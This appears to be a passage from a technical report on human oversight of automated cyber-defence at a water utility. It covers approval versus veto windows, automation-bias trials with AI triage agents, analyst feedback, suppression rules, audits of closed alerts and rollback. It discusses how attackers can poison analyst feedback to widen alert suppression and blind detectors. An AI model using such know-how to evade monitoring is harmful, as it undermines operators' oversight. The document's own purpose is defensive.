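Approval before action and a veto window have different results mainly when nobody answers. Take 100 alerts like the pump alert, 15 of them real, and suppose that 12% of requests go unanswered whether or not the attack is real. Approval before action would leave 1.8 real attacks unblocked, while a veto window would cause 10.2 needless blocks. The 1:8 ratio used earlier for a temporary block treats an unblocked attack as eight times as harmful as a needless block. The total harm is then 14.4 units with approval and 10.2 with a veto window, so the veto window is slightly better. For isolating the station, at 1:2, the totals are 3.6 and 10.2, so it is better to wait for an answer. An action should go ahead without an answer only if the alert's probability already justifies it.

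When a utility approves software's actions in advance, the software is in practice acting without oversight unless someone reviews those actions later. The utility should therefore name a reviewer and set a deadline for the review.

Dual approval adds most when the two approvers know different things. Two analysts looking at the same screen may make the same mistake, and an analyst who sees a colleague's name already on the form may sign without checking. For isolation, one approver should come from security and one from the plant.

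### The chance that someone can intervene in time

To measure whether human approval is a meaningful check, Kang and colleagues define an intervention probability:

$$P_{\mathrm{int}}(s,t)=\Pr[\text{qualified override within }\tau_O\mid s,t]$$

Organisations can use past acknowledgements, tests of the override channels and on-call records to estimate the chance that a qualified person can override the software within a time limit $\tau_O$, given the software's control state $s$ and the time $t$.

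Suppose the water utility holds 50 drills and a qualified person answers 44 of them within ten minutes. The estimated response rate is 88%, but with so few drills the 95% confidence interval runs from about 76% to 94%. The rate may also be much lower at night. If staff answered all 40 daytime drills, they answered only four of the ten at night, so the relevant rate for a Sunday at 02:22 is 40%.

If an action needs two approvers who each answer 88% of the time, independently, the chance that both answer is 0.88 × 0.88, or about 77%. If either approver is enough, the chance that at least one answers is 1 − 0.12 × 0.12, or about 98.6%. Independence is doubtful, since an intruder who disables the utility's phones would cut off both people. If the two always missed the same requests, both figures would be 88%, and having a backup approver would not improve the chance of getting an answer.

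The utility would fail the audit that Kang and colleagues propose, which requires 95% of overrides to arrive within the limit. Their model also holds the organisation running the software more accountable as the intervention probability falls, so a utility that left an agent active all night with nobody on call could not blame only the supplier. However, the measure does not show whether a person who was able to intervene would have made the right choice.

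### When security and operations disagree, or nobody answers

Security staff and plant staff can each be wrong about the cause of an event. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, published in August 2026, describes the smaller of the two Polish heat and power plants, which supplies about 50,000 people. Its turbine and water treatment system stopped while contractors were doing maintenance. Plant staff assumed that one of the contractors' engineers had made a mistake and reported the stoppage only for information. CERT Polska knew of similar events elsewhere and correctly suspected an attack. At the Illinois water district in 2011, outsiders wrongly inferred an attack from a foreign login that the utility had requested.

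Therefore, neither the operator nor the security team should have the final say on what happened, but each can approve actions in the area it knows. The operator should approve anything that may change the physical process, and the security team should approve actions on user accounts and the office network.

If they disagree, staff can immediately take the mildest useful action that both accept, while the incident commander decides about the rest. Marsh might agree to the block but refuse isolation. Staff would then start the block and record her refusal with its reason. The commander could reasonably overrule a refusal based on cost or inconvenience, but a refusal based on danger to people should stand until somebody has removed the danger.

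The rule for an unanswered request must be set before an incident. The pump's action boundary sets a maximum wait of 15 minutes, so if Marsh had not answered by 02:36, Reid could have applied the 30-minute block himself and kept calling. Isolation would still have required two people. The record should distinguish "no answer" from "refused", because many unanswered requests indicate a staffing problem.

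### A prototype that keeps the roles apart

*Design and Evaluation of a Controlled Post-Alert Incident Orchestration and Response Subsystem* shows how software can enforce this division of authority, using a prototype meant for schools and universities. Fixed rules set an alert's severity and choose the playbook. A small language model running on the same computer writes advice but cannot change the severity, the playbook or the time limit. An administrator approves or rejects the action, and only a separate response engine can change the firewall. The software checks its list of protected addresses when an alert arrives and again just before acting, in case somebody has added an address in between.

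The rules gave the intended result in all 30 boundary cases. In a test that skipped the language model and the firewall, the queue completed 100 events in 14 seconds without duplicates. With the model included, processing an alert took about 33 seconds on average over 30 alerts, and the model accounted for most of that time. When eight alerts arrived together and the model could handle only one at a time, the longest wait for the model was almost two minutes.

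The model's advice did not justify the delay in these tests. In 30 runs on invented cases, the rules and stored reference texts alone passed every automatic check. With the model added, 18 runs passed, and the software had to correct the model's output in every run. The cases matched categories that the rules already covered, so a model might be more useful for an unfamiliar alert. Still, a utility could send the operator the request at once and add the written analysis when it is ready.

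Severe alerts in this design may go straight to containment, while medium ones wait for approval. That makes sense on a campus network, where a severe attack spreads quickly and a wrong block inconveniences some students. In a plant, severity alone is a poor reason to skip approval, because the most severe alerts often concern the equipment that a wrong response would damage most.

The researchers ran everything on one laboratory computer with simulated alerts and did not test it with administrators. Their ten approval tests confirmed that the software handles a "yes" or "no" correctly, but did not measure whether the person answering would make the right decision.

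### Does approval improve decisions?

Approval prevents mistakes only if the approver rejects bad requests. People often rely too heavily on automated advice and discount information that contradicts it, which is called automation bias. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the strength of this bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. Security practitioners in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) ranked over-reliance as a greater concern than fabricated output, and only a minority would trust a language model to decide alone.

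The best evidence from security analysts comes from a randomised trial, *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025), in which 167 professionals each classified 25 emails as malicious or not. One group saw an AI agent's verdicts and reasons, and a control group did not. The agent had made no errors on the original emails, so Bono created some by reversing its verdict and attaching a plausible reason. Each set of 25 contained one attack labelled harmless and one harmless email labelled malicious. Bono also told the advised group that about 80% of "malicious" verdicts and 95% of "not malicious" verdicts were correct.

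| AI verdict | Advised analysts who judged the same way | Control analysts who judged the same way |
|---|---|---|
| "Malicious", correct | 88% | 82% |
| "Malicious", wrong | 54% | 48% |
| "Not malicious", correct | 86% | 65% |
| "Not malicious", wrong | 46% | 17% |

The agent's advice made analysts much more likely to accept a "harmless" label, whether or not it was right. Analysts who received the advice missed 46% of the attacks that the agent had labelled harmless, compared with 17% in the control group. The differences for "malicious" labels were not statistically significant.

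Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how much worse a missed attack is than a false alarm. In each queue, the agent labelled 20 emails harmless, 19 of them correctly. At the rates in the table, its advice reduced false alarms on these emails from about 6.7 to 2.7 per queue but raised missed attacks from 0.17 to 0.46. The advice therefore did more harm than good on these emails if a missed attack was more than about 14 times as harmful as a false alarm. This threshold would be higher if the agent mislabelled fewer attacks as harmless.

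Bono concludes instead that analysts gain little from reviewing emails the agent calls harmless, because they mostly agree with it. But the advised analysts still caught 54% of the attacks the agent had mislabelled. Automatically closing the emails it called harmless would have missed all of those attacks. Missing them may be acceptable for a large company's reported emails, but hardly for alerts about a pump controller. Bono works for Microsoft, which makes the agent. The control group also saw its emails in random order, while the advised group saw suspected attacks first, so the order may explain part of the difference between their results.

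A wrong "malicious" verdict on an email is the nearest equivalent to a wrong request for containment. Advice made little measurable difference to how analysts judged these emails, but analysts without advice also misjudged nearly half of them, so this is not very reassuring. If the utility's staff answered 88% of requests and, like the advised analysts, rejected 46% of the wrong ones they answered, a veto window would stop only about 40% of wrong actions.

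*Bridging Expertise Gaps* (Tariq, Singh and colleagues, 2025) reports a smaller experiment with network traffic. Twenty-four people with computing backgrounds, none of them professional analysts, judged two samples alone and then two with help from GPT-4. They found 59% of the intrusions alone and 75% with help. Participants corrected a wrong answer after good advice in 14 cases, abandoned a right answer for bad advice in five, and ignored good advice in six. Everyone worked alone first, so practice may account for some of the improvement. In a separate test with emails, definite wording raised the odds that people followed the assistant almost fivefold.

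*Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences* (Malamas and Koutras, 2026) observed a similar effect of assertive wording in a simulated SOC. It also reports that people who had good early experiences with the AI came to accept its alerts almost automatically, while those who noticed an early mistake kept checking and overriding it even after it improved. However, all participants saw the same alerts in the same order, so those who stayed sceptical may have been more cautious to begin with.

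Approvers at a utility will also see mostly false alarms. In *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*, participants worked 40% more slowly when 86% of alarms were false than when 50% were. Their precision, the share of accepted alarms that were real, was 47% lower. Much of that drop may have occurred because fewer of the alarms were real. If an analyst accepted 80% of real alarms and 20% of false ones in both conditions, precision would fall from 80% to 39%. The slower work is better evidence that frequent false alarms wear people down.

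Together, these experiments give fairly good evidence that advice helps when it is right, and that reviewers who see the advice first catch fewer of its mistakes. None of the experiments tested an operator approving containment in a plant.

### Judging before seeing the advice

Requiring people to commit to an answer before they see the AI's recommendation can reduce over-reliance, according to earlier research cited in *Trusting the Tool* (2026). That paper, which studies over-reliance in language models that use other software, also cites evidence that explanations can make over-reliance worse, but help when checking the AI's answer is easier than solving the problem alone. These findings come from AI-assisted decisions in general, so it is uncertain whether either measure would help a control-room engineer working at night.

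At the utility, Marsh could enter her choice after seeing the observations, the missing work order and the three possible responses, but before seeing the software's recommendation. The record would include her first choice, her final choice and the reason for any change. This might take an extra minute. After a year, the utility could count how often the recommendation changed someone's mind and how often the change was right, which it could not do from a log of final decisions.

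Wording also affects whether the operator checks an alert or just agrees with it. "Block recommended, 15% chance of an unauthorised change, program not read" includes details the operator can check, while "Malicious activity detected" does not. Rajhans suggests displaying known blind spots in the same place, such as a device type missing from the training data.

Drills can test judgement as well as speed. The utility can include a wrong recommendation that a careful reader could spot, such as a block on the wrong controller, in a few drill requests and measure how often staff refuse it. Supervisors need to tell staff that such drills happen and ensure that no drill request can reach the real firewall. In their university study, Banstola and colleagues briefed analysts on the tool's limits and left the final decision to them, but a briefing alone may not be enough. Bono's participants had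 also been told the agent's error rates.

### Is human approval too slow?

The argument against waiting for a person to approve an action is that modern attacks are too fast. Intruders automate the destructive stage, so the damage may be complete within seconds or minutes, while people need minutes to read a request and longer if they are asleep. If so, requiring approval always gives the intruder a head start. Kang and colleagues note that generative AI is also shortening the time between the discovery of a weakness, its exploitation and the response, but say that fully unattended defence is not yet ordinary practice.

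The Polish attacks are recent evidence for this argument. At the larger heat and power plant, which serves nearly half a million customers, the intruders used a wiper, a program that destroys files. CERT Polska named it DynoWiper. It overwrites at most 4,096 stretches of 16 bytes in each file, so it can ruin even a very large file by writing no more than 64 kilobytes. The intruders distributed it through the Windows mechanism that administrators use to apply settings to many computers at once.

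Automatic protection did stop this wiper. Antivirus software failed to recognise the file, but the plant's endpoint detection and response (EDR) software watches running programs on each computer and can halt them. The EDR software used canary files, which trigger an alert when a program starts to change them. CERT Polska reports that it stopped the overwriting on more than 100 machines where the wiper was already running. The intruders tried a slightly modified version the same day and failed again. A person asked to approve each halt would almost certainly have been too late for many of the machines.

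The protection had limits. The intruders used a remote console to start a server from a separate copy of Linux, then overwrote parts of the server's disks. At the wind and solar farms, the same wiper damaged some control-screen computers, and the intruders loaded corrupted software into controllers that still had default passwords. The farms lost contact with the grid operator but kept generating electricity. EDR on office-type computers could not have protected those controllers.

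The success also involved a narrow kind of automation that people had authorised in advance. Stopping one program on one computer does little harm if the alarm is false, and legitimate programs seldom need to alter a canary file. This does not show that software should shut down turbines or isolate pumping stations by itself. Ndichu and colleagues surveyed research on AI in SOCs and concluded that the evidence does not yet support fully autonomous decisions in security-critical work.

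A further reply is that the destructive stage was quick but followed a longer intrusion. Suspicious activity at the larger plant began in March 2025, nine months before the wiper ran, and the EDR flagged a probable attempt to steal passwords during that time. It is unclear whether the same group was responsible throughout. At the smaller plant, CERT Polska found that the intruders scanned the control network eight days before the attack and connected to three controllers on Christmas Day. On the final morning they were active from about 05:30 and attacked the control systems at around 07:00. People would have had time to act on these signs if somebody had noticed and investigated them.

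The plant's staff, working at human speed, also limited the damage there. They began recovery at about 07:30, while the intruders were still in the network, and kept the outage short without interrupting heat or electricity to customers. They reset the controllers and reloaded saved programs, which erased the controllers' logs. Putting recovery first was probably right in late December, but it left investigators with less evidence.

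The need for speed is therefore a reason to authorise actions in advance when a mistake would do little harm, and to have a person decide earlier on the rest. At the water utility, nine minutes passed between the alert and the block, which is too slow if the new logic is running the pump dry. Even an instant response to the alert might not have helped, because the workstation had already begun writing the program. The firewall could instead block new programs unless the control room has opened a maintenance window. An engineer called out at night would then have to phone Marsh before changing the pump's program, and she could ask what the change was for while the old program was still running.

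## Recording analysts' feedback and using it to change the detector

At 02:40 the on-call engineer phones the water utility's control room because the firewall has blocked her second attempt to load a program. She has been connected to the engineering workstation from home since 01:58 to fix a pump that kept cutting out. Tom Reid, the analyst, calls her back on the number in the staff directory in case the caller is an intruder. At 03:40 a technician reads the program from the controller's local port and finds that it differs from the approved copy only in the pump's start delay.

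Reid can now fill in the sixth part of the decision record:

| Feedback | Entry |
|---|---|
| Verdict | Benign true positive. The workstation did write new logic, and the engineer had authority to do it. |
| Reason | Emergency repair, with the work order filed afterwards. |
| Evidence | Program comparison at 03:40. The remote-access log names the engineer's laptop. |
| Given by | Tom Reid. No software suggested a verdict. |
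| Certainty | 80% after the phone call, 98% after the program comparison. |
| History | 02:23 undetermined. 02:45 benign true positive, provisional. Monday 10:15 confirmed by the maintenance manager. |
| Use | Do not train the detector on this alert as a harmless logic write. |

The history row keeps the earlier verdicts because someone may later ask why staff blocked an engineer's repair, and at 02:23 nobody knew it was a repair. The "given by" row lets the utility find an analyst's other verdicts if some prove unreliable. It also records whether software suggested the verdict, because a person who merely accepts a suggestion adds little independent evidence.

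### Four verdicts

| Verdict | Meaning | Example at the pump | What to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | Someone without authority did it | An intruder loaded the program with a stolen login | Keep the detection and save the case for later tests |
| Benign true positive | The alert was right about the activity, which was authorised | An engineer loaded the program during a repair | Supply the missing context, such as work orders |
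| False positive | The activity that the alert describes did not happen | The detector mistook a routine reading of the program for a write | Correct the rule or model |
| Undetermined | The evidence cannot settle it | Nobody can tell who used the shared account | Collect better evidence next time |

The earlier probability estimates counted both benign true positives and false positives as false alarms, because neither involves an intruder. The feedback entry has to separate them because they need different fixes. It also needs an "undetermined" category. Nearly a quarter of the alerts at the Illinois research centre remained unexplained, and recording such alerts as harmless would create training examples whose labels have no evidence behind them.

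### What the wrong verdict teaches the detector

Suppose Reid had closed the pump alert as a "false positive". The utility's anomaly model uses only the hour and the type of command, so it cannot distinguish an authorised write from an intruder's. If analysts label a few dozen night repairs as false positives and engineers retrain the model on those labels, it will give night-time logic writes lower scores.

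If the detector stopped scoring the type of command, a write at 02:14 on a Sunday would score only the 30 points for the hour. The alert threshold is 70, so the next intruder to load a program at that hour would raise no alert.

Choosing the right category doesn't prevent this by itself, because many training programs accept only two labels, malicious and harmless. If the utility converts every benign true positive to "harmless", the model still learns the same thing. The utility can leave these alerts out of retraining or give the model a third feature that records whether a work order exists.

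It can also leave the model unchanged and mute any alert that has a matching work order. In the earlier example, a work order accompanies 180 of the 200 false alarms a year and 5% of the 3.8 real alerts. Muting these alerts would spare analysts 180 false alarms a year and hide about one attack every five years. Muting every alert from the workstation would spare them only 20 more false alarms a year and hide all the attacks.

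One hidden attack in five years may still be too many for a town's water supply. The utility could instead move these alerts to a list that somebody reads each morning, which avoids interrupting staff at night but keeps the alerts.

### From a verdict to a changed detector

A verdict should not change the detector until somebody has confirmed it. Reid's verdict was not confirmed until Monday, and others may take much longer. At the larger Polish heat and power plant, suspicious activity began nine months before the destructive attack, so an alert that seemed harmless in March might have looked very different in December. Staff need to be able to reopen a confirmed verdict and find every detector change that relied on it.

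Confirmed verdicts can change a detector in four ways. The most direct is a suppression rule, which hides or downgrades alerts that meet stated conditions. For the pump, the rule might apply to alerts involving one workstation and one controller while a work order is open. A second person who knows the plant should review those conditions, because an analyst may not realise that the workstation also programs the chlorine-dosing controller. The rule should expire, perhaps after 30 days, unless somebody renews it with fresh evidence. The system should still store the suppressed alerts so that staff can check them.

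Analysts can also ask for a higher threshold. Raising it from 70 to 91 would have suppressed the pump alert, but it would also suppress alerts for every other kind of activity that scores between 70 and 90, including kinds that no analyst has judged. Before approving the change, a reviewer should check every past alert it would have hidden. Somebody must then recalculate the detector's probabilities.

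The utility can also use analysts' verdicts as training labels, but it should use only confirmed ones. A second analyst should judge a sample of the same alerts without seeing the first analyst's verdicts. If the two often disagree, they should find out why before the utility retrains the detector.

The fourth use of feedback is to rewrite a language-model agent's instructions. One new sentence, such as "treat signed programs from known suppliers as trusted", can alter decisions on many kinds of alert, so staff should test each revision on the whole collection of past cases, not just the few that prompted it.

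All four changes need testing on held-out attacks, which are recorded attacks that nobody used to design the change. A utility that sees few attacks can add recordings of exercises, intrusions at other utilities and unauthorised program changes staged on a spare controller. If the changed detector misses an attack that the old one caught, the change should not go live until somebody has explained the miss and accepted it in writing.

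### Software that imitates analysts

Sophos, a company that monitors other organisations' networks, has automated much of this loop. *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* (Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette, 2025) describes software that predicts whether an analyst would put an alert into an investigation. If that looks unlikely enough, the software closes the alert before anyone sees it.

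AACT bases its prediction mainly on what analysts did with earlier alerts that reported the same kind of attack or involved the same user or machine. It calculates the share of these alerts that analysts investigated over the past day, week and month, both for that customer and across all customers. It also uses the time since this kind of alert last appeared. A model made of many small decision trees turns these figures into a score.

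The dataset covers 1,202,868 alerts over six months. Analysts put 161,886 of them into investigations. Before testing AACT, the researchers removed 728,834 alerts that it had closed while running live. In tests on the rest, AACT could remove 34% of alerts from the queue with a false-negative rate of 1.5%. In live use over six months, it processed about 3.1 million alerts and closed 61%, with a reported false-negative rate of 1.36%.

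A rate of 1.5% would mean about 2,400 wrong closures among the investigated alerts in the dataset. Analysts would probably miss fewer incidents than that, because an average investigation contained about five alerts and analysts can still find an incident after losing one of them. However, the test uses the analyst's decision as the ground truth, and Sophos immediately labels any alert left out of an investigation as benign. If an analyst overlooked an attack and AACT would have closed the same alert, the test counts that as a correct closure. Two of the three researchers work for Sophos.

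AACT also responds to new decisions almost immediately, which helps when an attack is spreading. However, most alerts at Sophos are triaged within 1 to 16 minutes, much sooner than anyone could confirm the decision, so a hurried mistake can affect the scores of similar alerts the same day. The method needs far more alerts than a small utility has. With about four alerts a week, the utility's weekly shares would mostly be based on one or two cases of each kind.

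Removing AACT's own closures from the training data is a sound precaution. If the software were trained to treat its own closures as proof that alerts were harmless, each closure would make further closures more likely, even if no person had checked the alerts. But this leaves only the alerts that the software passed to people, which may differ from the ones it now closes.

### Learning to defer

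The same gap affects learning to defer, a family of methods in which software decides some cases and passes the rest to a person. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (2022), which draws on fraud detection, points out that the software receives no human judgement on the cases it keeps. Those cases also differ systematically from the ones it passes on, so developers cannot simply retrain it on everything. One remedy is to send people a small random share of the cases the software would have kept.

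*Adaptive alert prioritisation in security operations centres via learning to defer* (Jalalvand, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that learns from analysts' feedback. Four classifiers first give each alert a severity. A second model then accepts that severity or asks an analyst, and learns from rewards and penalties based on the analyst's answers. In a simulation of 12 weeks with about 400 alerts an hour, the system rated critical alerts more accurately than the methods it was compared with, by 13–16% on one public dataset and 60–67% on another. It also sent 37% fewer alerts to the analyst on the first dataset.

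The experiment used a simulated analyst that worked 48 minutes of every hour and spent between 1 and 4.5 minutes on each alert. The researchers took its answers from the severity labels supplied with the datasets, so it was never wrong. The results therefore measure how well the method uses perfect feedback.

This matters most for the part of the design that stores each alert the analyst has judged and applies the same verdict to later matches without a new review. Reusing verdicts saves work and does no harm if the analyst is always right, but a real analyst's mistake could be repeated indefinitely. The researchers had also removed the machines' addresses from the data, so alerts about different machines could match. At a utility, a verdict on an alert about the pump controller might then be applied to an alert about the chlorine-dosing controller.

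In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) observe that fatigue and cognitive biases change a person's reliability over time, but most work on deferral, in which a model passes some cases to a person, assumes it is fixed. Their method checks how the person's recent decisions turned out before passing on another case. It suits tasks where the right answer arrives soon after the decision. In a SOC, nobody may discover for months that an analyst wrongly closed an alert, so an exhausted analyst's recent record could show no errors.

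### Forbidding missed threats

AACT allows a small rate of wrong closures in order to shorten the queue. *REFINE* (Chen, Long and Wang, 2026) is designed to allow none. It writes and revises the instructions for a language-model agent that dismisses or escalates alerts at a large company. It drafts the instructions from 100 past alerts of one kind, applies them to batches of five, and rewrites them after examining the mistakes, giving priority to missed threats. It then selects the most accurate version that missed none of the threats among the 100 alerts. If no version qualifies, people continue to review all the alerts.

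One run shows why the restriction is useful. For alerts about possible theft of Windows passwords, the first draft escalated almost everything and was right on 56% of the 100 alerts. A revision then allowed the agent to dismiss activity that met four conditions for being "trusted". The revision looked like an improvement on accuracy alone, which rose to 86%, but the agent now missed two of the eight threats. REFINE's final version reached 91% without missing a threat.

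The researchers then tested the instructions on 150 later alerts of each kind. The figures below are averages of three runs, and the last column is calculated from the reported accuracy.

| Kind of alert | Threats in the 100 past alerts | Threats missed later | Harmless alerts closed later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing email | 50 | 0 of 66 | 34% |
| Suspicious program on a computer | 40 | About 12 of 60 | 76% |
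| Windows password theft | 8 | 0 of 19 | 47% |
| Contact with an attacker's server | 9 | 0 of 5 | 98% |

For suspicious programs, the instructions that had missed nothing in the past missed about a fifth of later threats. The other automatic methods missed more, but the restriction clearly applies only to attacks the company has already seen. Among password-theft alerts, nearly 88% of the harmless ones came from programs absent from the earlier data, such as new security software, and the agent escalated many of them. These escalations create extra work, but they are much safer than missed threats.

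Chen and colleagues plan to sample closed alerts after release and rewrite the instructions as soon as the sample contains a missed threat. For each rewrite, they take new examples from the latest period and drop the old ones, because standards change. For example, an address that once deserved escalation may be harmless after the firewall has blocked it. That reasoning works for a company with plenty of recent threats, but a water utility might have none from the past year, so it should keep old attacks in its tests and remove one only for a stated reason.

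The ground truth was again the analysts' daily decisions to dismiss or escalate alerts. The researchers treat disagreement between analysts as a difference in standards, since two people may reasonably disagree about which alerts deserve time. But whether an engineer had authority to change a program is a question of fact, so if two analysts give conflicting answers, one must be wrong. A feedback entry should therefore record the verdict separately from the decision to investigate.

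### How far analysts agree

In *Constraint-Aware Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (Ghifiardi and Rachman, 2026), three analysts at an Indonesian telecommunications company judged the same 2,000 alerts. One escalated 62% of them, another 24% and the third 17%. Their agreement was no better than chance. The third analyst escalated fewer than 5% of the alerts that the company had earlier judged to be threats.

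Haste may be part of the explanation. The researchers describe sessions of about 45 minutes, which would leave less than a second and a half for each alert unless the analysts judged them in bulk. Few SOCs work at that speed, but the result is a reason to be cautious about labels produced quickly and without context. A detector trained on one of these analysts' labels would behave quite differently from one trained on another's.

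The main part of the study compared three ways of ranking 74,909 alerts from the same company. Analysts had called about half of these alerts threats. One model learned from rewards for good escalations, one looked for unusual events, and one for departures from harmless activity. Many alerts had identical recorded features, so the researchers ranked 503 groups of alerts. They report benign shares of 0%, 4.1% and 0.7%, respectively, among the 32 groups that each model ranked highest. These groups differed largely between models, which suggests that combining the models could reveal more threats.

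These shares are hard to reconcile with the alerts that the researchers gave to analysts. Threats made up 43% of the alerts drawn from the first model's top groups and 38% of those drawn from the second model's. Counting groups instead of alerts may explain some of the gap, but a utility should not expect a queue with almost no harmless alerts.

The study also shows how analysts' verdicts can feed back into the data used to predict them. One input was the category that the company's monitoring system had given each alert. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, this category alone predicted the analysts' verdicts with a score of 0.995. Without it, the model that looks for unusual events fell from 0.71 to 0.41, worse than guessing. Ghifiardi and Rachman confirmed that they converted the category into a number without any training. They warn, however, that someone may have used past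 verdicts to update the monitoring system's rules. Analysts may also simply follow the category on their screens. In either case, a model could score well by reproducing an earlier judgment.

The four systems rest on different kinds of ground truth:

| Study | Data | Ground truth | What the test cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turcotte and colleagues | 1,202,868 alerts from Sophos customers | Whether an analyst put the alert into an investigation | Attacks that analysts overlooked |
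| Chen and colleagues | 250 alerts of each of four kinds | Analysts' daily decisions to dismiss or escalate | Attacks that analysts overlooked |
| Jalalvand and colleagues | About 806,400 simulated arrivals from each of two public datasets | Severity labels supplied with the datasets | The effect of mistaken or tired analysts |
| Ghifiardi and Rachman | 74,909 alerts from one company | Analysts' verdicts | Overlooked attacks, and verdicts that follow the system's own category |

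### Suppression that widens

Suppression rules often begin as a way to cope with too many alerts, but Ndichu and colleagues warn that skilled attackers can exploit the blind spots blanket rules create.

A narrow rule can become a blanket one through several reasonable steps. The utility might first mute alerts about logic writes to one pump controller during approved repairs, and set an expiry date. A month later, the same repairs trigger alerts at two other stations, so somebody extends the rule to all pumps. Work orders often arrive late, so somebody drops the requirement that the repair be approved. Somebody then removes the expiry date because it has become a nuisance. Each person sees a small change from the previous rule, but the final rule mutes alerts about any program that anyone loads into any pump controller.

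Past harmless alerts support these steps less than they seem to. Even if one in five alerts of some kind came from an attack, ten harmless ones in a row would occur about 11% of the time. Once the rule is active, analysts stop judging these alerts, so they record no new verdicts that could show the rule is wrong. A reviewer should compare each extension with the original rule and count all the alerts the rule has hidden since it began.

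An attacker can also encourage this widening by triggering many harmless-looking alerts of one kind until staff mute them, then hiding the real attack among them. This is a form of feedback poisoning, which means corrupting the verdicts or examples that a detector learns from. Chen and colleagues assume that nobody manipulates REFINE's data or labels. Any system that quickly lowers the priority of alerts that analysts keep dismissing is probably exposed to this tactic.

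The best protection is not to mute an alert just because it is frequent. Before muting one, staff should identify the cause and confirm it from a source that the suspected machine does not control, such as the engineer who did the work. They should separately investigate a sudden rise in harmless alerts. The utility can also list a few detections that nobody may mute, such as a new program in a controller, but let staff lower the priority of these alerts during confirmed repairs.

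### Auditing closed alerts

To estimate how often a closed alert was a missed attack, the utility can draw a random sample from all the alerts that people, software and suppression rules have closed or hidden. A second analyst then judges each sampled alert without seeing the first verdict.

Suppose the second analyst reviews 300 closures and finds no missed attack. If a share $m$ of all closures were missed attacks, the chance of a clean sample would be $(1-m)^{300}$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $m$ at which that chance falls to 5%:

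$$m=1-0.05^{1/300}\approx\frac{3}{300}=1\%$$

A sample of $n$ closures with no missed attacks gives a bound of about $3/n$ when $n$ is above about 30. One missed attack among the 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

A bound of 1% may be far too high. AACT closed about 1.9 million alerts in six months, so a 1% error rate would mean that 19,000 of them came from attacks. The audit is also easy to pass when attacks are rare. If one alert in 10,000 is real, software that closed every alert without looking would produce a clean sample of 300 about 97% of the time. The auditor would need about 30,000 clean reviews to lower the bound to one in 10,000.

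The bound also depends on how reliably the reviewer recognises attacks. In Bono's trial, analysts who had seen a wrong "harmless" verdict on an attack caught it only 54% of the time, far less often than analysts who had not. If a reviewer with that catch rate finds no attacks in a sample of 300, the bound is no lower than about 1.8%, which is a good reason to hide the first verdict from the reviewer.

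The sample measures what share of closed alerts were attacks, but the utility also needs to know what share of attacks it closes. To estimate that, it can replay 60 recorded or staged attacks through the whole process. If staff and software escalate all 60, the 95% upper bound on the share closed is about 5%, at least for attacks that resemble the ones replayed. By the same calculation, REFINE's smallest test is weak evidence, because missing none of five threats is compatible with a true miss rate of up to 45%.

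With about 204 alerts a year, the water utility does not need to sample. At 15 minutes each, reviewing every closure would take about 51 hours a year. A larger organisation could add to its random sample a targeted one of newly muted patterns, cases closed after a search that found nothing, and alerts about plant controllers. It should keep the targeted results out of the estimate based on the random sample, because the targeted alerts are not typical of the rest.

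If either sample contains a missed attack, staff should immediately reopen the other alerts that the same suppression rule, model version or analyst closed for the same reason.

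## Rolling back actions, detector changes and wrong labels

By 02:41 the water utility knows that its firewall is blocking an emergency repair. Removing the block is a rollback, a return to a known earlier state. A utility may also have to roll back a change to its detector, or withdraw wrong verdicts along with every model trained on them. These three jobs need different saved states and different people in charge:

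| | Containment action | Detector rules or model | Labels and the models trained on them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The activity proves authorised, the threat has gone, or the action does more harm than good | Missed test attacks, a jump in false alarms, or crashes | A reviewer finds that an analyst or a labelling rule was wrong |
| Saved state | Firewall rules, account settings and equipment positions from before the action | The previous version with its threshold, calibration and settings | Every earlier label set, and a list of what used it |
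| Who may order it | The person who approved the action, and the operator if the process could change | The detector's owner, or the analyst on duty in an emergency | The label set's owner, once a second analyst confirms the errors |
| Steps | Confirm the cause, remove the action, restart equipment in order | Stop the release, switch back, repair affected machines | Withdraw the labels, trace their use, retrain, reopen alerts |
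| Check | The rule has gone and the process runs normally | The old version catches the test attacks again | No active model or rule depends on a withdrawn label |
| Beyond recovery | Lost water and time, and secrecy if an intruder noticed | Damage from attacks missed in the meantime | Verdicts on traffic that the utility has since deleted |

Reversing an action, a detector change or a label leaves the other two in place. If a faulty rule led staff to isolate a pumping station, withdrawing the rule prevents more false alerts, but the station stays isolated and the alert may enter the next training set labelled "malicious".

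### Blocks that expire and changes that need confirming

An expiring block has its own end time, so the firewall removes it even if everyone forgets about it. The firewall itself should keep the timer. If a separate server has to send the removal command and that server fails, the block stays in place indefinitely.

Expiry is too slow for a block that does damage at once. A badly written rule could cut off the control room's view of the pump, or the analyst's own connection to the firewall, leaving the analyst unable to undo it. NETCONF, a standard protocol for changing the settings of network devices, addresses this with a feature called the confirmed commit. Under the rules quoted in RFC Editor's *RFC Errata* (2013), a device applies the change immediately but must restore its earlier settings unless a second, confirming command arrives in time. The default limit is 600 seconds, and an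 administrator can cancel the change sooner. Juniper's *Commit the Candidate Configuration Only After Confirmation Using NETCONF* explains that if a change locks administrators out, the device therefore reverses it after the deadline.

Despite its name, a "confirmed commit" is a change that still needs confirming. Once staff confirm it, it no longer reverts automatically, and they need a saved configuration to undo it.

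At the water utility, the analyst Tom Reid could send the block at 02:23 with a two-minute limit. Helen Marsh in the control room would check that she could still see the pump and stop it, and Reid would then confirm the change. If he had lost his connection and could not confirm the change, the firewall would return to its earlier settings at 02:25. The 30-minute expiry has to be a separate setting, because confirming a change makes it permanent.

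The device must also restore its earlier settings if it reboots before the deadline, or if the connection that made the change ends and the administrator did not choose to let the change outlast it. An intruder who can reboot the firewall or break Reid's connection could therefore remove an unconfirmed block, so the time limit for confirming should be short. Restoring the whole configuration could also erase an unrelated change that a colleague made during those two minutes.

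### When an action stops halfway

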